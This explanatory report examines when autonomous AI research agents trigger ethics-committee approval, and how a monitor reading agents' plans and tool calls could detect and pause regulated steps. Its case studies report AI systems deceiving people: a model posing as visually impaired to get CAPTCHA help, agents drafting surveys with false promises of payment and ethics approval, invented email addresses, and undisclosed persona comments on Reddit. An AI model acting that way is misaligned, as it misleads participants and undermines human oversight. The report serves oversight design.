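# When an Autonomous Research Agent Needs Ethics Approval: Matching Legal Triggers to Detectable Actions

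## Prior approval, research agents and what a monitor can see

Prior approval means that a committee must review research before it starts. Laws, funders and institutions require it for studies of people and animals, some genetic engineering, and biological work that could be misused. Until recently, a person took every step that triggered the requirement, such as posting a recruitment notice, signing an order form or opening a patient file. AI research agents, which plan and carry out research by calling software tools with limited human direction, can now take some of these steps. A study can therefore begin without anyone noticing that it needs approval.

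A monitor, software that reads an agent's plans, tool calls and results, might instead notice when the work needs approval. How well it can do this depends on what the rules require and how much of that appears in the agent's records, and the match is imperfect.

### The committees and the four outcomes

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research with human participants; many other countries call the equivalent body a research ethics committee. The Common Rule, the federal policy on human-subjects research, governs this review and is published online as eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. An IRB under that policy has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews research on animals. An institutional biosafety committee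 (IBC) reviews work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA joined together or made artificially). Research that could make a pathogen more dangerous also falls under a separate US policy of July 20, 2026.

Under each of these rules, a project can be out of scope, exempt, approved or prohibited, and what an agent may do next depends on which.

The Common Rule, in the eCFR text, applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and its definition of research excludes journalism, oral history and official public health surveillance. A project that lacks that federal connection or falls under one of those exclusions does not have to go to an IRB under the Common Rule. Another law may still apply, because the Common Rule does not displace state, tribal or foreign laws that give people more protection.

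An exempt project is different from one outside the rule, though people often confuse the two. It meets the rule's conditions for coverage but fits a category that the rule releases from most of its requirements. Some categories exempt a study only after a limited IRB review. Somebody also has to make the determination, the official decision that a project is exempt or outside the rule. In its answers to common questions about investigators' duties, HHS, the US health department, recommends that institutions not let investigators decide independently that their own research is exempt. An agent that concludes "this survey is exempt" and carries on has made that decision independently. The guidance is non-binding and older than the current version of the rule, but the department says it still reflects its general thinking.

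Approval means that an IRB has reviewed the research and that it may go ahead at a given institution, within the constraints that the IRB and other authorities set. Investigators must go back to the IRB before they change the study, unless the change removes an apparent immediate hazard to participants.

A prohibition can apply to one project or to a whole class of work. A full IRB meeting can disapprove a study (a single reviewer using the faster "expedited" procedure can approve one but cannot refuse it), and the institution's officials cannot approve a study that the IRB has not approved. Some work cannot be permitted by any committee. For example, no IBC can authorise the development of a biological weapon. Escalating an action, which means pausing it and sending it to a person or committee for a decision, makes sense when a committee could approve it, but a monitor should stop an action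 that no committee could approve.

### What an agent does, and what it leaves behind

The clearest examples of agents reaching the regulated step come from psychology, where online platforms let a program recruit people and collect their answers. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system with two nested loops. The inner loop proposes mathematical models of how people think, fits them to data and criticises them. The outer loop designs an experiment to test the models, launches it online and analyses the responses. In three independent sequences of human experiments, the system produced theories that fitted the data better than those generated from the scientific literature. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) reports a comparable system that was connected to the recruitment platform Prolific and had 288 participants in its first study.

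Much weaker systems can get to the same point. AI Digest's *Research Robots* gave six off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, a computer each, internet access and a group chat, and told them to design, run and write up a human-subjects experiment. Over two weeks the agents recruited 39 people but left out the experimental condition. Newer models would probably do better, but an IRB exists partly to catch studies like this one, which reached real participants without a working experiment. Before approving a study, an IRB must find that the procedures are consistent with sound research design and do not expose people to unnecessary risk.

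Agents of this kind leave records of their plans, tool calls, results and messages. A tool call is one logged request to an outside system, such as publishing a survey or placing an order, with its parameters. The result is what that system sends back. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline of the same project, shows how much can accumulate around the calls, including brainstorming documents, calculations of how many participants the study needed, and a tally of 39 responses against a target of 126.

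Some of these records are more reliable than others. A tool call is good evidence of what the agent did, while a plan is evidence only of what it set out to do, and a closing summary is the agent's own account. In AI Digest's timeline, for example, a language model wrote the summary, and a note on the page warns of possible inaccuracies. Messages can be false. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, describe a case in which a language model sought a person's help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and claimed to be a person with a visual impairment. A monitor also has evidence only if someone has built the logging. The same paper warns that an agent working without human oversight may act on sensitive data without generating clear logs, which would make misuse nearly impossible to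 audit.

*From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 requirements for an agent that helps scientists analyse data at European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The agent must break a request into verifiable goals, ask for human approval before sensitive actions, and close each task with a narrative summary. Reporting the conversations between user and agent to staff is an optional requirement. That ranking seems reasonable for X-ray data but close to backwards for ethics approval, since the conversation may be the only place where the user has said what the work is for.

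### Who the investigator is when software acts

The Common Rule defines a human subject roughly as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information for research, and it defines interaction as communication or contact between investigator and subject. Because both definitions refer to an investigator, someone could argue that when an agent sends the questions and reads the answers, no investigator has interacted with anyone, so there is no human subject and nothing to review.

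The official guidance does not fully settle whether an agent can be an investigator. HHS interprets "investigator" as any individual involved in conducting the study, which includes obtaining information by interacting with people, obtaining identifiable private information, obtaining consent, and analysing identifiable data. An agent can do all of these, but HHS's examples of investigators are all people (physicians, nurses, teachers, students). HHS's *Investigator Responsibilities*, a recommendation from the department's advisory committee on human research protections, notes that the regulation does not directly address investigators' roles, unlike the Food and Drug Administration's rules.

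Still, the argument is weak. A researcher who sends a questionnaire through a mail-merge program has herself communicated with the recipients. An agent chooses more of the wording and timing than a mail-merge program does, but it works on a task that a person set, through accounts that a person or institution supplied. The Common Rule also places duties directly on institutions, so an institution engaged in covered research must comply whether a person or software carries out the work. This is an inference from the rule's text, whose definitions do not mention software agents, and a regulator could later write a more exact rule.

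A more useful test is to ask what role a person doing the same thing would have. Ohio University's *Engagement, PI Eligibility, and Study Roles in Human Subjects Research* gives examples of people who probably do not count as investigators if they do nothing else on the project, including a professor who forwards a recruitment email without answering questions about the study and a transcriptionist who types up an interview as a paid service. By that standard, an agent that forwards one notice has done clerical work, but an agent that writes the notice, answers the replies and records consent has done an investigator's work, and a person must be responsible for it as an investigator.

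Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) make the ethical case for keeping the duty with people in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. They distinguish causal agency, the capacity to make things happen, from moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices. On their account, someone is morally responsible for an action if they caused it, are a moral agent, and had an obligation that bears on it. They give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage but cannot act on moral principles. The parent can, had a duty to supervise, and contributed by failing to do so. Current research agents are like the child in that they cause things, but the researchers see insufficient evidence that these agents understand a duty or have any inner motivation to fulfil it.

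They write about authorship and do not discuss the duty to obtain ethics approval, but their argument extends to it easily. Seeking approval is an obligation attached to an act, an agent cannot hold obligations, and so the obligation stays with the people and institutions that use the agent. Even a critic of their view of authorship would have trouble rejecting this step. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that the sciences do not need authors to be answerable for whole papers, but accepts that AI systems cannot be answerable for them. An IRB needs somebody answerable because it imposes conditions and expects reports of problems.

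Resnik and colleagues discuss two stronger objections. They concede that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency and would grant current systems a degree of it. The second objection is that universities do not usually hold a principal investigator fully responsible for a student's misdeeds, so it seems unfair to hold one responsible for an agent's. They answer that the alternative leaves nobody responsible, which they call morally indefensible. They add that US rules allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness, and that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would qualify. This answers the fairness objection only if the researcher had a realistic chance to review the output. When an agent sends a recruitment message at three in the morning, its user has no such chance unless somebody has set it up to pause for approval first.

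The argument also shows that some person is responsible, but not which one. In their February paper on human values, Resnik and colleagues list the candidates as the people who oversee and review the system's work, the developers who designed it, and the company that made and sold it. They worry about researchers who deflect blame with "the system made that call", and about projects that span several institutions with no single person in charge of the AI. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports a similar warning in an essay from its journal about a "responsibility gap". For approval triggers, each run of an agent should have a named person who is responsible for it, because otherwise the monitor has nobody to escalate to. Evaluators can still score the agent on whether it paused when it should have, but that score measures the reliability of a tool, and a poor score is a reason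 to repair or replace the tool.

### Splitting a trigger into elements

An approval trigger is the set of conditions, called elements, under which a rule requires review before an activity starts or continues. This report lists the elements of each trigger and sorts them by where a monitor could find out whether each one is met.

Some elements are visible in a tool call, such as the number of people on a mailing list, the species on an animal order, or the sequence in a request for synthetic DNA. A monitor can only infer others, mainly purpose, from the plan or the context. For example, a plan that mentions a journal submission suggests research, while a ticket from the complaints desk suggests some other purpose. The monitor needs outside records to find out who funds the project, which institution's policies bind it, and whether an IRB has already approved it.

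Because a trigger applies only when all its elements hold, evidence works unevenly. One element that is clearly absent clears the action under that rule. No quantity of elements that are clearly present will establish the trigger while another remains unknown. In terms of probability, for elements E₁ to Eₙ,

P(E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ) ≤ the smallest of P(E₁), P(E₂), …, P(Eₙ).

Suppose a monitor is certain that an agent is about to question real people, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that the purpose is research. Because the trigger requires a research purpose, the chance that it applies is at most 10 per cent. Exemptions and existing approvals change what follows once the trigger applies, but not whether it applies.

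An institution can change where an element falls in this sorting by making an outside record visible to the monitor, for instance by having the recruitment tool reject any call that lacks an approval number. *Closing the empirical loop* similarly confined the part of its system that ran experiments to the specific tools covered by its ethics approval. This leaves the monitor much less to check, although an agent can still use a permitted tool to run a study that the committee never saw.

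### The last reversible step

The last reversible step is the agent's final action before the regulated activity begins and can no longer be undone. On a recruitment platform, this is usually the step just before the study is published, because a draft affects nobody and can still be deleted. Once people have read and answered the questions, deleting the data does not undo the contact.

In *Closing the empirical loop*, the system prepared the study as a draft on Prolific. A person launched it manually after the researchers obtained approval from the Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee, an Australian body. Two experimenters monitored participants' messages throughout data collection. In *auto-psych*, the system's outer loop launches the experiments, so any check on an individual experiment has to happen inside the software or before the run begins.

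The law draws nearly the same line. Under the eCFR text, nobody may start federally supported, non-exempt research before the funder has received certification of the IRB's approval. This requirement does not cover planning. Health Information & the Law explains that a funding proposal with no definite plans for human subjects needs no IRB review before the award, but the project may not involve any subjects until the IRB has approved it.

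A monitor could check an agent's plan before any research begins. A false alarm at that stage would lead to only one extra question, and a true alarm would leave time for a committee that may review proposals only at scheduled meetings. The weakness is that the agent may not follow its plan. The AI Digest agents planned a study of how an AI's personality affects human trust, with 126 responses, but they ran a survey with 39 responses and no personality conditions. A check at the planning stage would therefore have assessed a different study from the one they ran.

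At execution, when the agent calls the "send" function, the monitor can see the recipients, the wording and the time. But by then the agent has built everything around that step, and a pause may last until the IRB next meets. The call details also establish only the act, and the sentence that explained its purpose may be thousands of lines back in the log or in another agent's log. It seems best for the monitor to record the purpose and raise a provisional flag at planning, then hold the last reversible step until somebody has compared the actual call with the plan and resolved the flag.

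### Fifty customers and a questionnaire

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells scheduling software to dental practices has given an agent access to its customer list and email account. The agent prepares a message to 50 customers with eight questions about how they reacted to a recent price rise and whether they still trust the company.

An agent could draft the same email in two different situations. In the first, a company's head of customer support wants to know why people are cancelling. In the second, a data scientist at the company is working with a university economist on a paper about price changes and trust, and a federal grant pays for the economist's share of the work. The tool call has the same recipients, subject line and text in both, so inspecting it cannot show which situation the agent is in.

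| Element or record | Kind | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Real people receive questions and can reply | Visible in the tool call | Recipient list and message text |
| The aim is generalisable knowledge, beyond one company's service | Inferable from plan or context | Task instructions, planning notes, messages with the user |
| A federal department supports or regulates the work | Outside records only | Grant and contract files |
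| An institution's own policy requires review anyway | Outside records only | The university's or company's policy |
| Somebody has already determined exemption or given approval | Outside records only | The IRB office's files |

The support survey is outside the Common Rule because its purpose doesn't meet the rule's definition of research. The trust study is probably covered. It might be exempt, as many surveys are, but neither the agent nor the data scientist should decide that. If the company had paid for everything and no university had taken part, the Common Rule might not apply to the study at all, even though the email would look the same.

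Say the company's agents send 1,000 questionnaires like this in a year and ten of them are research. A monitor that reads only tool calls can stop them all, causing 990 false alarms, or let them all through, missing ten triggers. Adjusting its threshold doesn't help, because the calls are identical. To do better, it needs information from the plan, the context or outside records, and often the quickest source is the person whose name is on the run. The monitor can hold the message and send her a question about what the company will do with the answers. If she replies that they will go into a paper, the question goes to whoever is authorized to make a determination. At that point, none of the 50 customers has been contacted.

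A later change of purpose is harder to deal with. The support team sends its survey by email without breaking any rule, and six months later the data scientist finds the replies and wants to use them for a paper. Opening the file of answers may now need review, but to a monitor it looks like an agent reading a spreadsheet.

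## Contacting people and running experiments on them

The Common Rule covers a project only if it meets the definitions of both "research" and "human subject", and many projects that meet both are still exempt. An agent satisfies most of the "human subject" definition once a person answers one of its questions. Whether the project is "research" depends on what someone was trying to learn, and the agent's email in the dental-software example read the same whether or not anyone was doing research.

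### Whether the activity is research

HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, part of the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An agent's work is almost always systematic, since a program that sends eight fixed questions to 50 people and tabulates the answers follows a method whatever its user intended. Most cases therefore depend on the word "designed", which refers to the aim of the activity.

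Publication is good evidence of that aim, but the definition does not mention it. A company can publish its customer-satisfaction scores without trying to learn anything general, and a laboratory can run a careful study of human memory and keep the results secret. An activity that fits the definition is research even if the programme it belongs to is not considered research, and HHS notes that some service programmes include research activities. A project tag such as "customer support" therefore gives a monitor only weak evidence that an activity is not research.

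The aim can change between the user's request and the agent's plan. A user may ask only why customers are leaving, and the agent may decide that the answers would make a good paper on prices and trust. If the agent forms that aim before sending the questions, it seems to be part of the design, and a monitor that reads only the user's instruction will miss it.

Four kinds of activity fall outside the definition. One is journalism, biography, oral history and similar scholarship that focuses directly on the specific people the information is about. An agent that interviews a retired engineer for her biography is not covered by the rule, but one that interviews 40 retired engineers to find out how engineers in general cope with retirement probably is, even if its user calls the project oral history.

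The other three exclusions depend on an outside authority. Public health surveillance qualifies only if a public health authority conducts, supports, requests, orders, requires or authorises it, and only as far as the authority needs it to track disease and similar threats. Criminal-justice work must be done by or for a criminal justice agency, under a law or court order, and solely for criminal-justice purposes. National-security work must be an authorised operational activity, as determined by each agency. If an agent decides by itself to ask a town's residents about flu symptoms, without a public health authority's involvement, the exclusion does not apply even if the agent's plan calls the work surveillance. A monitor should ignore that label and can check outside records for the authority's involvement.

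### Whether a person is its subject

A living individual is a human subject if an investigator, professional or student, obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with that person and then uses, studies or analyses the information or samples. A living individual is also a human subject if the investigator works with their identifiable private information or identifiable samples, even without contacting them.

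Emailed questions count as interaction, because they are communication with the subject. Intervention covers physical procedures for gathering information, such as drawing blood, and also manipulations of the person or the person's environment "performed for research purposes". Most research agents cannot draw blood. They can easily change somebody's environment, though, by altering a web page, a price or the tone of a chatbot. For research that works through contact, the elements combine like this:

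human subject = living individual AND information about that individual AND (intervention OR interaction) AND the investigator uses, studies or analyses the information.

Under HHS's wording, a person who answers an investigator's questions about herself is a human subject even if nobody ever learns her name. Anonymous surveys can therefore have human subjects, though people often assume they don't. Anonymity matters later, when someone asks whether the study is exempt. A monitor that clears every study without names or email addresses would miss a large share of online psychology research.

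An agent can also need ethics approval when the people it contacts don't reply. Suppose it sends two versions of a message to a few hundred office workers and logs who opens which. It has communicated with them, varied what they saw and recorded their behaviour. If the purpose is research, that is probably enough to require approval.

Some experiments of this kind count as clinical trials, even when no drug or hospital is involved. The Common Rule defines a clinical trial as a study that prospectively assigns people to one or more interventions to evaluate effects on biomedical or behavioural health outcomes. If the work is research, an agent would be running a clinical trial when it splits the users of a sleep app between two bedtime reminders to learn which one improves sleep.

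### Exempt surveys and benign interventions

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) exempts research only if all involvement of human subjects falls into one or more listed categories, so one non-exempt part makes the whole study non-exempt.

The survey category covers research that includes only interactions involving educational tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour. The study must also satisfy at least one of three conditions, which the Social Security Administration repeats in its own version of the rule:

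- the investigator records the answers in such a way that nobody can readily work out who gave them, directly or through linked identifiers;
- disclosure of the answers outside the research would not reasonably expose people to criminal or civil liability, or damage their finances, employability, education or reputation;
- the answers are readily identifiable, and an IRB has carried out a limited review, which concerns privacy and confidentiality.

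In the dental example, the replies arrive with email addresses attached. If the agent stores them that way, the first condition fails. The second probably holds, because few people suffer for complaining about scheduling software, although a receptionist who criticises her employer's choice of supplier might. An agent can meet the first condition by recording the answers without the addresses, a step that is visible in its code.

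The category for benign behavioural interventions allows a study to do something to people as well as question them. It covers adults who agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of information, which must come through spoken or written responses or audiovisual recording. The same three alternatives on identity, disclosure and limited review apply, according to Andrews University's *Exempt studies*. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* reproduces the definition of "benign", which requires an intervention to be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The investigator must also have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions.

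SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the committee that advises the health department on human research, explains that the behavioural intervention category is for research where IRB review would probably add little protection. Much of what agents now do on recruitment platforms fits that purpose, but experiments that the agent hides fit it poorly. A user who does not know about a test cannot agree to it in advance, so a covert comparison of two chatbot tones falls outside the behavioural category. It also falls outside the survey category because it includes an intervention. The rule permits deception about the nature or purpose of the research only if people have agreed beforehand to be unaware of it or misled about it.

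The phrase "no reason to think" may apply differently to agents, because an agent may write in its planning notes that some participants will find a question humiliating, while a human investigator's private doubts are not recorded. Whoever is responsible for the run then has a reason on file, whether or not she has read it. It would be sensible for a monitor to search the plan for such predictions before anybody relies on this exemption.

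### Who decides that a study is exempt

The regulations do not say who at an institution may decide whether research is exempt. *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, from the health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), advises that investigators not decide alone, because they may have a conflict of interest. An investigator wants to start her study, and an exemption lets her do so.

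Universities handle exempt research differently. Teachers College's *Get to Know a Review Category* requires researchers to submit all human-subjects research to the IRB, because "exempt" research is exempt from the federal requirements but still subject to state, city and institutional policies. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* describes a process in which the investigator completes a self-assessment and the university's compliance office then verifies the result. An IRB member also takes part if the study needs limited review.

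Oregon's division of labour would suit agents well. An agent can fill in a self-assessment from its own plan, probably more completely than a hurried researcher would, and attach the exact survey text. It should then wait for a determination. The regulations do not specify who must decide, so an institution could perhaps authorise software to issue determinations. But letting the agent that planned the study do so would recreate the conflict of interest, because that agent's task is to get the study done.

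A determination also covers the study as it was described. HHS advises investigators to consult the responsible office whenever planned changes might make an exempt study non-exempt. A human researcher faces this question a few times in a project, but a system like *auto-psych*, which designs a new experiment after each round of results, could face it every round. The office would therefore do better to rule on a range of permitted designs than on one questionnaire.

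### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, sets out ethical principles for medical research involving human participants, including research on identifiable human material or data. It applies whether or not the research is federally funded, and it does not exempt harmless surveys from committee review. It covers only medical research, so it does not apply to a study of how price rises affect trust, though it probably applies to the experiment with bedtime reminders.

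The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki was addressed mainly to physicians and encouraged others to adopt its principles. Physicians also adopted the 2024 version, but under it all individuals, teams and organisations involved in medical research should uphold the principles. This matters for research agents because the people who run them are often engineers or data scientists with no medical licence. The 2024 wording covers these people and their employers but gives the software no separate role.

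The Declaration requires researchers to submit the protocol, the written plan of the study, to a research ethics committee for review and approval before the research begins, and to return to the committee before amending it. A medical questionnaire that is exempt in the United States would therefore still go to a committee under the Declaration. The Declaration's practical force comes from the laws, funders and journals that require researchers to follow it, since it is not itself a statute. A monitor could escalate when a study has a medical topic, real participants and no committee approval on record, even when the Common Rule does not apply.

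### Agent actions that make contact

Most of the ways an agent can start research on people involve one of five actions. All five appear in tool calls, but each leaves open a question that can't be settled from the call alone.

| Agent action | What the call can show | What it leaves open | When to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a study on a recruitment platform | Interaction with participants; intervention too, if conditions differ | Whether a committee has seen this version | Before the draft goes live |
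| Sending recruitment messages | Communication with chosen people | Whether the message leads to a study or a sale | Before the first message |
| Posting under a persona | Communication, and possible deception about who is speaking | Whether anyone will analyse the replies | Before the first post |
| Varying what users see | Manipulation of their environment | Research purpose or product testing | Before the system assigns users to versions |
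| Paying participants | Strong evidence that people have taken part in something | What they took part in | Before the offer; the transfer comes too late |

Posting a study on a recruitment platform is the easiest of these actions to recognise, because people use these platforms largely for research and the listing contains the questions, the pay and the sample size.

Recruitment messages are harder to classify. Sending one may not yet obtain any information about the recipient, so on a strict reading she is not yet a human subject. But IRBs ordinarily review recruitment texts, because people begin deciding whether to take part based on what the invitation promises. Waiting for the first reply before checking whether approval is needed would also be a poor design, because the agent may already have sent 200 other messages that it cannot take back.

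Personas and varied content have many innocent uses, such as naming a chatbot or comparing two website layouts. The definition of intervention includes a research purpose, so the same page change can be an intervention in one project and ordinary product work in another. A monitor should treat a project as suspicious when it combines a persona or random assignment with a plan to measure how people respond and a hypothesis about people in general.

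Payments come late in a study, but they help find triggers that a monitor missed earlier. If an agent has made 30 small, equal transfers to strangers and has no study on record, somebody should ask what the money was for.

### Two studies that recruited volunteers

Explore Science, the Australian company behind *Closing the empirical loop*, was cautious with its 288 participants. After committee approval, a person launched the draft on Prolific by hand, although one more call to Prolific's interface could have published it. *Closing the empirical loop* describes the manual step as "not technically necessary" but useful for oversight and ethical compliance.

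The system also controlled only part of the experiment. People had supplied the experiment as a finished web page, with participant information, consent and a questionnaire built in. The system chose the hypotheses, the sample size and recruitment criteria such as age and vision. A committee could therefore know almost exactly what participants would see without knowing which hypothesis the software would test. Participants received about $4,500 in total, or nearly $16 each, while computing cost an average of about $114 for a complete project. Adding a few minutes of a person's time before publication would hardly affect the budget.

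The system never had access to information that identified participants. They were still human subjects under the Common Rule's definition, because the study collected information about them through tasks they performed for it. The Common Rule would not normally apply to an Australian company, however.

AI Digest let six models work together in a public experiment called the AI Village. Nobody had fixed the study materials in advance, so the agents' early plans promised payment, confidentiality and ethics approval that they did not have. AI Digest staff worried that this would mislead participants and sent three messages to steer the agents away from it. The confidentiality promise was false because everything in the AI Village is public. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents then removed that promise and warned people that anyone could read their responses.

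During the same project, GPT-5 drafted another survey on a different form-building site. The draft promised payment and claimed that the project had an ethics board, and both statements were false. No participant or other agent ever saw the draft, so GPT-5 obtained no information from anyone and no approval trigger applied. The draft is still a serious warning sign, because the ethics claim would have been just as false if the survey had been exempt, and people who rely on such a claim have not given proper consent. A monitor that checks only whether approval is required would miss the false claim. A rule that holds any text mentioning ethics approval until someone matches it to a real record would catch it at the drafting stage.

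The agents persistently tried to find people on Twitter, Discord, Reddit, LinkedIn and Hacker News, but suspended accounts, CAPTCHAs and login errors mostly stopped them. An email campaign to professors brought in almost nobody. According to AI Digest's own article, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the campaign and had invented most of the addresses. According to the AI-written timeline, Claude Opus 4.1 personally wrote to more than 25 professors. The two accounts may describe different batches of emails. An investigator would need the mail server's log to establish who wrote to whom.

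The 39 people who answered were subjects of an interaction but not an intervention, because the experimental conditions were missing. The survey, which asked about trust in AI recommendations, might well have qualified for the Common Rule's survey exemption if the rule had applied. Because the responses were public, that would have depended on whether anyone could identify the respondents and, if so, whether exposure could harm them. Nobody describes a committee or office making that determination.

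### Two studies whose participants had not signed up

An agent can also turn people into research participants while they are doing something else. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. None of these steps involves a human subject. But the team then made peer reviewers into participants by submitting three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, to see whether they would be accepted.

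The team obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's behavioural research ethics board and permission from the conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing any that might be AI-generated. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three AI-generated papers after review, including the one that scored an average of 6.33 and would probably have been accepted.

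To a monitor, the regulated step would look like a file upload to a conference website, a routine action for a research agent. An author who simply wants a paper published needs no ethics approval for the same upload. This upload was different because the team planned to study the outcome of the review. The design also involved not telling reviewers which papers were the AI papers, since they could not have judged those papers blind if they knew. The general warning and the chance to opt out let the team withhold this information without hiding the experiment itself.

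In late April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had been running an unannounced experiment there for months. The researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model had first inferred the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments.

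A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the study in April 2024, according to a statement the university gave to journalists. The study, which involved chatbots in online forums, was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion about values. The committee told the researchers that this study was exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and that the researchers were responsible for the project.

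So the committee knew about the chatbots and the forums, and the researchers did nearly the opposite of what it advised on disclosure and platform rules. It is less clear whether the committee knew about the personalisation. The moderators said that the researchers had switched, without consulting the committee, from the values-based arguments it had considered to arguments tailored to individual users. It is also unclear from the published statements whether the committee had seen the invented identities.

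If the Common Rule had applied, the study would not have qualified for either exemption. It would have failed the survey exemption because the replies were interventions, and the behavioural exemption because the users had not agreed to take part or to be deceived. An IRB would have had to review the study and decide whether it could waive consent. The Declaration of Helsinki would not have protected the users, because persuasion on a debating forum is not medical research.

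The Zurich case is the more useful of the two for anyone building a monitor. A monitor that only looked for an ethics file would have found one and let the agent post. To check the approval's scope as well, it would have had to read the committee's advice, notice that the prompts told a model to impersonate a trauma counsellor, and compare the two. Researchers had reportedly reviewed the comments before they went out, so human sign-off on each post did not prevent the problem either.

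### When experts rate a model's output

The hardest routine case is also one of the most common: a laboratory asks people to judge what a model has written. An agent sends the output to an expert, the expert returns a score, and the agent analyses it. The expert is alive, and the agent clearly communicates with her. Whether she is a human subject depends on the word "about", because the score could be information about her or about the text she read.

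Two 2026 papers reached seemingly conflicting answers about ethics review. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), Harvard Medical School's IRB determined that the study did not qualify as human-subjects research. The study gave 25 US physicians 50 clinical dilemmas in an online survey. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options that favoured different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each physician gave to four values, then compared the language models with the panel.

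That result is surprising given the text of the rule. One would have expected the IRB to call this human-subjects research and then, quite possibly, exempt it as a survey. The researchers communicated with living people and analysed their answers, and the individual profiles describe the physicians' own priorities. For 11 of the 25, the profile differed significantly from an equal weighting of the four values. The paper gives no reasons for the determination. The board may have seen the physicians mainly as a basis for comparison with the models. It may also have ruled on an earlier description of the project, since the file number begins with "IRB25" and the responses came in between January and June 2026. The physicians did see a consent screen that stated the purpose, the expected hour of unpaid work and their right to withdraw.

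*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tests how well AI agents plan chemistry experiments, using other language models to grade the agents' written reasoning. To check those grades, two labmates with chemistry expertise scored 60 pieces of reasoning without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers obtained no formal ethics review. They considered it unnecessary for two unpaid volunteers assessing model outputs, which in their view was not a participant study.

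Their conclusion is easier to defend than Harvard's. If the two labmates had disagreed wildly, the authors would have learned that their scoring scheme was unreliable, not published a finding about chemists. The paper does contain a little information about the raters, because it reports each one's agreement with the language-model graders separately. On one of the two skills, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.58. The acknowledgements name both people, so a reader who knows the group might guess which was which, though it is hard to see what harm would follow. A more realistic worry is that people find it awkward to refuse a favour to colleagues in the same laboratory.

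The ranking reverses on procedure, because the Harvard team asked a board and got an answer, though a puzzling one, while Kuroki and colleagues judged their own case. Strictly read, OHRP's recommendation covers decisions about exemption, not the prior question of whether a study has human subjects, and a Swiss university may not be subject to the Common Rule. But the conflict of interest is the same in both decisions, and an agent that reasoned as Kuroki and colleagues did could clear almost any study by calling its participants "annotators".

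A simple model of scoring makes the distinction more exact. Suppose rater i gives output j the score

sᵢⱼ = qⱼ + rᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where q is the quality of the output, r is the rater's own tendency and e is noise. Someone who evaluates a model wants to know q, and uses several raters so that differences in r average out. Someone who studies raters wants to know r. Chandak and colleagues did both kinds of work in one project. The 25 panel physicians made choices from which the researchers inferred personal priorities, which play the part of r. Eight other physicians labelled the cases by which values each option promoted or violated, and there the researchers wanted a correct description of the case.

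The reviewers in the AI Scientist experiment fall between these cases. Their scores measured the quality of three papers, but the experiment also tested whether human reviewers would accept work by a machine, which depends partly on the reviewers themselves. For that reason, the British Columbia board seems right to have treated them as participants.

A monitor cannot see q or r in the call that sends out a rating task, but it can often tell which one the agent plans to estimate. Questions about the rater's age, profession or opinions suggest r, as does analysis code that reports a separate result for each rater. An experiment that labels the same text "written by a doctor" for half the raters and "written by an AI" for the rest is even clearer evidence of r, because it varies what people see in order to measure their reaction. If none of these signs is present, an institution could reasonably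 obtain one determination for a whole class of rating tasks and let the agent work within it. The agent should request a new determination if it later starts sorting the scores by rater to find out what kind of person prefers which answer.

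## Using data and specimens about people

An agent can make someone a human subject without contacting them. Under the second test in HHS's version of the Common Rule, a living individual is a human subject if an investigator doing research "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" that person's identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens (samples such as blood or tissue).

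This could happen with the dental-software survey described earlier, if a data scientist later reuses the replies for a paper. Under HHS's 2018 guidance on coded data, an investigator who uses information they already hold for research is "obtaining" it. If the Common Rule applies to the data scientist's project, the customers probably become human subjects when her agent starts analysing their replies with the email addresses attached.

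Agents will often reuse data, because recruiting new people costs money. Explore Science's system, for example, used one dataset for three studies.

### What counts as private and identifiable

Information has to be both private and identifiable. Private information includes information about what people do in a setting where they can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It also includes information that people gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record or a customer's complaint to a supplier. A post on an open forum usually fits neither description.

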